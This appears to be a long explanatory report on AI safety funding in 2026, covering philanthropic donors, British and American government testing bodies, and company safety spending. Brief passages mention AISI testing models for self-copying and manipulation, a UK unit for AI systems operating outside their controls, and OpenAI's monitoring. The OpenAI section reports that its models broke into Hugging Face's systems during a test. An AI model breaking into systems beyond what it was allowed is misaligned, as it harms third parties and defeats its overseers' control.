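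The platform is also meant to stop donors from waiting for one another. If two donors like the same project, each would prefer the other to pay for it, and the project may get nothing. According to Lightcone Commons, donors who want to fund the same project divide its cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. If one is giving $8 million and the other $2 million, they pay $80,000 and $20,000 of a $100,000 grant.

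The organisers planned about $20 million in grants for the first round, and by 1 November they expected about $45 million. Much of this money comes from donors who were already active. The funders include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, an older fund that made many small grants and announced its closure in August.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger donor. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", but gave no schedule for paying it.

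By early December 2026, the foundation had approved roughly $1 billion in grants across all its programmes, or 4% of the $25 billion it had pledged. It had paid out nearly $200 million by late September, or 0.8% of the pledge. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would need 25 years to fulfil the pledge.

AI safety will receive only part of this money. The foundation's resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, up from nothing in 2025, but this is a guess based on the $130 million in resilience grants that the foundation was finalising in June. No list of those grants was public by November, so outsiders could not tell how much would go to research on advanced AI.

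The programme is still small. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs it, and the foundation has publicly named only two other members of his team. AI safety researchers have no way to apply to the programme for money.

### Other funders

Several other organisations expect to give much more in 2026 than in 2025. The table below uses Manifund's figures, and the amounts for 2026 are a mix of targets, recommendations and estimates.

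| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Commitments on track in September |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target, since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit of its plans for all causes |
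| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million | Target, over $60 million raised by August |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Organisers' forecast for one round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, so most of the money it counts goes directly from those donors to the recipients. It also runs its own funds, including one for frontier AI that supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

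Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on the misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. It also funds animal welfare and work on reason and democracy, so some of its $100 million will go to causes other than AI.

Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and focuses on Europe and Asia. In 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. According to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), they expected to allocate about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

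Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds academic research. Its 2025 safety grants went to 27 projects. Safety is a small part of its work on AI, most of which aims to make AI more capable or use it for beneficial purposes. Its 2026 figure is especially uncertain, because by 1 November it had named no winners from the year's three calls for safety proposals.

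Funders do not always give the money they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the statement is no longer on the foundation's website.

### The FTX Future Fund

The field's worst funding failure happened in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then one of the richest supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. AI safety was one of its main interests. By September it reported about $160 million in grants and investments across all its areas, which made it one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic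 risks.

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 for taking his customers' money.

Researchers who had hired staff or left jobs because they had a signed grant lost their funding. Grantees who had already been paid could not be sure of keeping the money, because the managers of FTX's bankruptcy tried to recover donations for its customers. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed in 2023 to return about $27 million. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, but also paused most new commitments in the same area while it considered how much less money the field would have.

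Bankman-Fried's companies had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. The bankruptcy managers sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

### Dependence on a few donors

No other AI safety donor has collapsed in this way, but the field's funding remains concentrated. Coefficient accounted for about 72% of the 2025 giving that Manifund lists, and accounts for about 54% of the total expected for 2026. This drop in share depends on other funders reaching their targets. If Coefficient gives $1 billion and the rest give half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share will still be about 70%.

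Counting organisations also makes the field look more diverse than it is. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient, is paying for 46% of SFF's 2026 main round, and planned to give about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons. An organisation funded by all three could lose much of its support if he stopped giving.

When the largest donor declines to fund a topic, other donors may take the refusal as a judgement on quality, and potential founders may not start organisations in that area. By 2024 Good Ventures had told Coefficient's staff that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Critics argued that this discouraged people from building links with conservative politicians, since Good Ventures provided most of the money that Coefficient influenced and other donors turned down many of the grants Coefficient referred to them.

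Coefficient's AI policy staff replied that they regularly recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars available for it. They thought good proposals were scarce, not money. Critics answered that people who expect a refusal do not send proposals. Either explanation would result in few applicants, so the number of grants cannot show which is right. Better evidence would be whether new groups appeared once other donors publicly offered money for this work.

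Concentration also has advantages. A large funder can employ specialists, support an organisation for years and make a $160 million grant, which most other funders could not afford. But Coefficient is trying to attract more donors. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion to all causes. Over $200 million of that came from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, more than double the previous year's amount. Moskovitz also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons, which lets people outside Coefficient choose where some of his money goes.

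### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Many safety donors have also invested in AI. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) had taken part. Donors behind four of the funders in the table above therefore invested in the same AI company. The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer tie to an AI company, because its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares.

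If AI companies lose most of their value, AI safety donors may become poorer at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Chen (2026) asked how the field would cope if leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed, though he did not have their accounts. A commenter suggested that such a crash might matter less than it seems, because slower AI progress would also make safety funding less urgent. That holds only if the crash comes from a technical slowdown. If a price war or a lost lawsuit ruined one company, AI research could continue elsewhere while the money for safety shrank.

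Donors can also have conflicts of interest. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may gain from weak regulation, or from rules that burden its competitors. The donor's grantees may hesitate to criticise the company, even if nobody asks them not to.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this worry. Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, most of which would probably reduce the value of AI shares. People who expected AI to become powerful had reason both to invest early and to fund safety, so owning shares does not show that a donor's concern is insincere. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, because there is no record of the topics that nobody proposed.

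Coefficient addressed part of the problem in October 2026. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity, and it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would donate the shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy work could affect. According to the foundation, Coefficient expects to have invested several hundred million dollars in this way by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is uncertain.

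The policy removes Coefficient's own incentive to favour the companies it invests in, but it does not cover shares that its donors hold personally. This gap will matter more if shareholders of Anthropic and OpenAI become major donors, as Stan (2026) expected in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and asked Berger about its reputation as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger rejected the label and said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

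Astralis has a stricter rule. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and it says that no single donor dominates its funds. The rule makes it easier for Astralis to fund scrutiny of AI companies, which it is considering. Astralis still has some connection to AI investors through Macroscopic, its partner in the 2026 call for proposals. The rule also excludes donations from AI company employees, which may become the largest new source of safety funding.

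## Government money for AI safety

Governments pay for tests of new AI models, for grants to safety researchers, and for defences against cyberattacks and biological threats that AI could make worse. Ministers often announce all of this together, so a headline figure for "AI security" can be several times the amount spent on safety research. Britain publishes more detail about this spending than most countries and has the largest known budget for a government body that tests advanced AI.

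### The UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ministers wanted the taskforce to make these models safer and to strengthen Britain's AI capability. By November 2023 the taskforce was working mainly on safety. That month, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

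In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's remit was serious risks with security implications. The technology secretary told Parliament that it did not work on freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias, which his department dealt with elsewhere. The government also announced a new team to study criminal misuse. Most of AISI's budget therefore fits the narrow definition of AI safety, though some of the crimes it studies, such as fraud, would not cause a catastrophe.

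The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its parent department at the time, published figures in October 2025 that give this amount as the institute's planned budget for the year to March 2026. For the following four years, DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year, or £240 million in total, to "maintain current operations", though inflation would reduce what that money could buy. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and that actual spending might differ.

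AISI's £240 million was about 0.4% of the department's planned research and development budget for those four years. It was less than half of the £558 million for the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for units such as the kilogram and the second.

On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI much more, "an additional £120 million investment", without saying how many years it would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included £10 million a year for studying AI's effects on jobs and £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute (Stan, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, 2026). Stan gave no period for AISI's money either.

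If AISI receives the £120 million in equal annual amounts, on top of the existing £60 million a year, its annual budget depends heavily on how many years the new money covers.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Three years, April 2027 to March 2030 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years, April 2026 to March 2030 | £30 million | £90 million |

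Spending the committed £120 million over three years would fit the government's existing spending plans, which end in March 2030, but the three-year period is a guess. Nobody can properly work out the annual spending until the government publishes a schedule.

### What AISI's budget buys

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as teams for policy, operations and strategy. It tests leading AI models before and after release. Some tests measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack, or check whether users can get around its safety features. Others check for abilities that would make a model hard to control, such as copying itself or manipulating people.

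AISI also does its own research on making models behave as intended and on overseeing models that might not. It releases some of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, for other researchers to use and build on.

AISI gets access to unreleased models through its relationships with their developers. This gives a small public body information it could not buy, but makes its tests depend on the companies' goodwill. The government also has other dealings with these companies. When the government renamed AISI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies improve public services. A government that hopes to buy a company's product may find it awkward to publish a damaging test of it, although there is no evidence that this has influenced AISI's results.

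According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026, after working with developers and the American government. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how Britain should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

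The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, compared this sort of expertise to Britain's first factory inspectors in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Narayan explained that early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports paying for technical staff, but the inspectors enforced a law, whereas AISI mostly gives advice.

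AISI also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Adding this sum to its budget would overstate its funding, because the programmes also serve many other researchers.

### Security spending that is only partly about AI safety

AISI's £120 million was part of a package worth around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Four days later, the Chancellor, John Healey, added further items in his Budget, which brought the total to more than £700 million, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The individual sums Reuters and Koopman list add up to about £685 million.

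| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Detecting biological threats and developing treatments | £165 million |
| Cyber defence of infrastructure and the wider economy | £130 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Investment in British AI companies, and AI research and procurement contracts | £120 million |
| Chip design, local AI projects, economic research and a prize for public services | £86 million |
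| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million |
| Cyber security of hospitals, schools and other public services | £24 million |

About 70% of this money is for security of some kind, but only AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit deal mainly with the behaviour of AI systems. Together they account for £160 million, or 23%. The new unit will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. This is close to what AI safety researchers worry about most, but the unit will handle incidents, while AISI and its grantees do most of the research on preventing them.

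The biosecurity money is harder to classify. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Both could limit the harm if someone used an AI model to design a pathogen. They would be just as useful against a natural epidemic, so counting the full £165 million as AI safety would overstate government spending on it.

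OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, twice the government's cash contribution. This support is in-kind, and the laboratory may use much less than the maximum. The credits also give the laboratory a reason to depend on two of the companies whose products AISI tests.

Some of the cyber money pays for uses of AI that have no direct connection to making AI safer. A £70 million centre will use AI tools to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A further £60 million will pay for a National Cyber Shield, including a £25 million fund for British companies. Earlier government pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Better models make such weaknesses easier to attack, so this work reduces a harm from AI, but hospitals and power stations would need protection from human hackers anyway.

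### The American testing centre

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and gave it its present name in 2026.

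ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, the British institute. That fits AISI's planned budget of £60 million, or about $80 million in October 2026. If AISI's budget rises to £100 million, the fraction will fall to about one-thirteenth. The Genesis Mission, the American programme for using AI in science, is worth more than 500 times CAISSI's yearly allocation.

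Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so the centre may spend less.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

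CAISI used to publish some of its test results, including a 2025 comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026 it stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre may still be giving its findings to officials and developers, but outside researchers can no longer check its methods, and voters cannot see what they get for the $10 million.

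Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, leaving the centre able to run more tests but less free to publish the results.

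The president has asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards.

### The House bill and the 2027 budget

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, a total of $120 million.

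An authorisation only permits funding. To provide the money, Congress has to pass a separate appropriation, usually each year, and it can choose a lower amount. A list of government safety spending that includes the $120 million therefore counts money that Congress has not yet appropriated.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for the responsibilities the bill would give the centre. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre would need. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to hold up the bill. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

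The money would come through the annual appropriations bill for commerce, justice and science. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended a total of $81.06 billion. It named AI among several strategic fields in which NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF) should support research to make the United States more competitive. Research on faster chips or better models would serve that aim just as well as safety testing, so this general support for AI should not be counted as safety money. The full $20 million for CAISSI in the House bill would equal about 0.025% of the Senate committee's total.

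### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays outside researchers. Its £5 million Challenge Fund, for example, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as preventing AI misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

A larger programme, the Alignment Project, combines money from governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million ($20 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). By 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million.

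The project's government backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British funding agencies. Its corporate backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and its philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. Some backers contribute computing instead of cash. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic offered dedicated computing when the project began. Private investors can also fund projects that might become businesses.

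The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *The Alignment Project* describes awards to over 60 projects, ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. The average was at most about £450,000. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and about one in thirteen succeeded. Researchers from any relevant discipline could apply, including mathematics and cognitive science. Outside advisers help set the programme's direction, and AISI's own alignment researchers can work with grantees throughout their projects.

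Pooling money lets researchers write one application when they might otherwise need several, and lets small funders use AISI's expertise. It also lets AI companies support research without choosing the recipients alone. Companies still have some influence over the project. One of its advisers, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and some grantees need computing that companies provide. Academics and several governments are also involved, which makes it harder for any one company to steer the money. The public total does not show how much each backer contributed.

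As with regranting, adding the £27 million to the backers' own budgets would count much of the money twice. The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, lists more than £15 million in grants among the things its own funding makes possible. AISI describes a single fund and does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, so the £27 million is not an annual figure.

When the Alignment Project launched, Transformer, a publication that Open Philanthropy funded, compared it with Open Philanthropy's giving. By Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, reports $168 million for that year, but that total also covers security and fieldbuilding. Compared with the $12 million, the Alignment Project looked like a major new source of money, but it looks much smaller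 beside philanthropic giving in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the launch, now leads Resolution, whose single grant of $160 million from Coefficient is about eight times the Alignment Project's initial funding.

### Safeguarded AI and AI Forge

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. In 2024 it announced Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. In the original design, researchers would write a mathematical model of the setting where the system will work, such as a power grid, and state which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI system would then have to prove that its plan keeps the risk of those outcomes below a set limit. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the plan.

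A proof of this kind would be stronger evidence than a test, because a test covers only the cases that someone tried. But the proof applies to the real world only if its mathematical model is accurate enough. Such a model is more plausible for a power grid than for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

Safeguarded AI is a small part of ARIA's work, and its £59 million covers several years. The UK government plans to raise ARIA's annual budget from £220 million to £400 million by 2029/30, for research that includes robots to help with adult social care. The increase may not include any money for AI safety.

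The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on understanding how AI models work, keeping them under control and protecting them from attacks. The plan proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military research, lead the programme with help from CAISI and the NSF. DARPA and the NSF now have a joint programme called AI Forge. Both agencies have their own budgets, so CAISI's $10 million understates what the American government spends on AI safety.

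In 2023, the NSF announced $10.9 million in grants for research on the safety of systems that learn from data, through a partnership with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Lists of government grants and lists of philanthropic grants may therefore both include this money.

### Other governments

The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. It enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which gives it legal powers that AISI and CAISSI lack. It also has units that promote AI research, robotics and the use of AI in industry, so its total staff is a poor measure of European safety work. A better indication is a contract the Commission put out to tender in 2025, worth about €9 million, for outside help with assessing risks from general-purpose models.

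Canada gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. This was about 2% of the C$2.4 billion package for AI in the 2024 budget, of which C$2 billion was for computing. Australia announced an institute in late 2025 with A$29.9 million.

Singapore's official figure is the S$50 million that the government put into the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre, in 2022. The centre became the country's AI safety institute in 2024, but it also works on technologies such as privacy protection, so an unknown part of the money went on other subjects.

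Japan set up its AI safety institute in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body with many other tasks. The institute draws on staff from several ministries and agencies and does not appear to have a separate official budget. China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and government-linked institutes, with no published budget. Chinese safety research could be substantial without appearing in any international comparison, because these institutions pay for it from their general funds.

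### A rough annual total

Only three of these testing bodies have budgets that convert easily to an annual figure. Together they come to about $97 million.

| Body | Official figure | Approximate annual amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60 million planned for 2026/27 | $80 million |
| US CAISSI | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million |

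Britain accounts for more than four-fifths of this total, so a decision by its finance ministry can change it substantially. If AISI receives its extra £120 million over the three years from April 2027, the total will rise by about $54 million a year.

Governments spend more than the table shows, because it leaves out the EU, Japan, Singapore and China, as well as ARIA, DARPA and the NSF. The British cyber and biosecurity programmes would add much more, but they belong, if at all, only in a total for spending to reduce all harm from AI.

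## What AI companies spend on safety

AI companies probably spend more on safety than governments do, and perhaps more than philanthropists, but none of the leading developers appears to publish a total. Company accounts group costs by function, so safety researchers' pay and computing costs usually fall under R&D, together with the cost of training new models.

Anthropic's R&D costs came to $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, but that total does not show what share went to safety. At that pace, a 1% share would be about $195 million a year, twice the combined budgets of the British, American and Canadian testing bodies. A 5% share would be about $974 million, close to what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

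Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing because it wanted to look normal to investors. If so, investors may learn less about its safety work than about its other costs.

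Google DeepMind's costs are even harder to separate because its parent company, Alphabet, includes them in its own accounts. Outsiders therefore gauge safety spending mainly by staff counts, shares of computing, published papers and grants to outside researchers.

### Staff counts

The most widely quoted count of safety staff at the leading AI companies is a "rough estimate" by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of her column, she estimated that about 373 full-time staff work on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

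According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose how she counted safety roles or what she included in the term. The definition matters because a company's safety staff can include red-teamers, who attack models to find weaknesses, and trust and safety staff, who deal with abusive users, as well as alignment researchers. A count of all of them could be several times as large as a count of alignment researchers alone.

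Companies also vary widely around this average. Mentat cites reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. If both figures are consistent with Olson's count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 170 between them.

The share of a company's staff who work on safety can fall even as its safety team grows, if the company hires faster in other areas such as sales. Epoch AI analysed job openings at leading AI companies and found that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Safety's share of research staff would be more informative, but Olson's total does not provide it.

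Headcounts also leave out computing. If each of the 373 people costs $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, together they cost $373 million. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.9 billion on staff and other non-computing costs. At the same ratio, computing for safety teams would add about $530 million, for a total of roughly $900 million. This is an illustration, since the cost per person is a guess and safety teams may get less computing than other researchers, as some at OpenAI say happened there.

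### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

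OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount did not grow as the company bought more. Many readers took the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. The announcement did not explain how the company would spread the computing over the four years. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

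Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year and its supply then tripled every year, roughly as its spending on computing has since 2023.

| Year | Total computing | Share if the problem gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

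In this example, OpenAI could keep its promise in full and still use no more than 2% of its computing power on the problem. That would be a lot for a single research topic, but much less than the headline suggested.

In the announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said that many other teams would contribute too. It described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation.

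### What the team received

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. The team instead got computing power through OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

Researchers who needed more between those reviews could ask for "flex" computing. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

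The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without the only member influential enough to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

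Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining staff to other parts of the company. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Some may also have been angry about how the team was treated. But Kahn had six sources, and Leike made the central complaint under his own name, so the evidence that the team was short of computing power is strong. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker, because the sources described one team's budget and the announcement had mentioned contributions from others.

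In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing on AI safety research. OpenAI said it would do so over several years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports that answer, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, and listed the safety of existing products separately. If it now counts work on existing products, the promise becomes much easier to keep. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the computing power it has used so far.

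### Monitoring and outside assessors in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI gave another figure of about 20%, this time for monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system for monitoring the company's riskiest work added that much to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

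The 20% also applies only to the computing the system covers, not to all the company's computing. If the system covered a tenth of the roughly $50 billion of computing OpenAI has committed to for 2026, a full year of monitoring would cost about $1 billion, and if it covered a hundredth, $100 million. Either sum would pay for a lot of research, but monitoring is an operating cost, and it can stop a dangerous model from doing harm without helping researchers learn how to build a safer one.

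OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It used the time to attack its own research systems and strengthen them. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. It made these changes after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, and after it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety rules. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

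A delay of this kind can cost a company more than its safety researchers do, because competitors may gain customers in the meantime. Counts of safety staff or grants would not include this cost. Part of it is income the company never earns, which would not appear even in detailed accounts.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such access is valuable to researchers but hard to price. Philanthropists may also pay some of the cost of checking OpenAI's models. Apollo Research, for example, has received money from the foundation of the German investor Jan Beckers, according to Manifund.

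### Published papers

Papers are easier to count than budgets, and they show what a company has shared with other researchers. But the computing for a paper can cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to many millions. Companies also keep some work private to protect their products or to avoid helping attackers.

The Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. A list of the team's publications would leave out any experiments it lacked the computing power to run.

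### Deciding which projects are safety

To publish a safety budget, a company would have to decide which projects count as safety. Suppose it spends $20 million on studying whether models deceive their supervisors, $30 million on blocking dangerous requests and $150 million on training models to follow instructions. It could report $200 million of safety spending by counting all three, or $50 million by treating the training as product development.

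Ren and colleagues tried to make such choices less arbitrary. Their 2024 study compared models' scores on safety tests, including tests of human preferences, with their general capability. Scores on many of the tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, rose closely with both capability and the computing used in training. Scores on tests of social bias were much less closely related to capability. On a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing", and they propose defining safety research by goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability.

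The correlations are a limited guide for budgets because companies that can afford the most capable models can usually afford more safety work too. Capability and safety scores could therefore rise together even if the safety work caused the improvement in safety. Training the same model with and without that work would give better evidence than comparing finished models from different companies.

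The proposed definition is also open to dispute. A technique that made models more capable would fail the separability test, even if it also prevented a serious accident. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include the technique if its purpose was to prevent harm. But companies could abuse their definition more easily, because outsiders can measure a model's performance more easily than they can establish a technique's purpose.

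### The case that safety and product quality overlap

Companies have their own reasons to resist a sharp division between safety and capabilities work. Customers do not want a model that ignores instructions, leaks their data or deletes their files, so work on reliability can both improve a product and reduce harm. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on how to control much more powerful ones.

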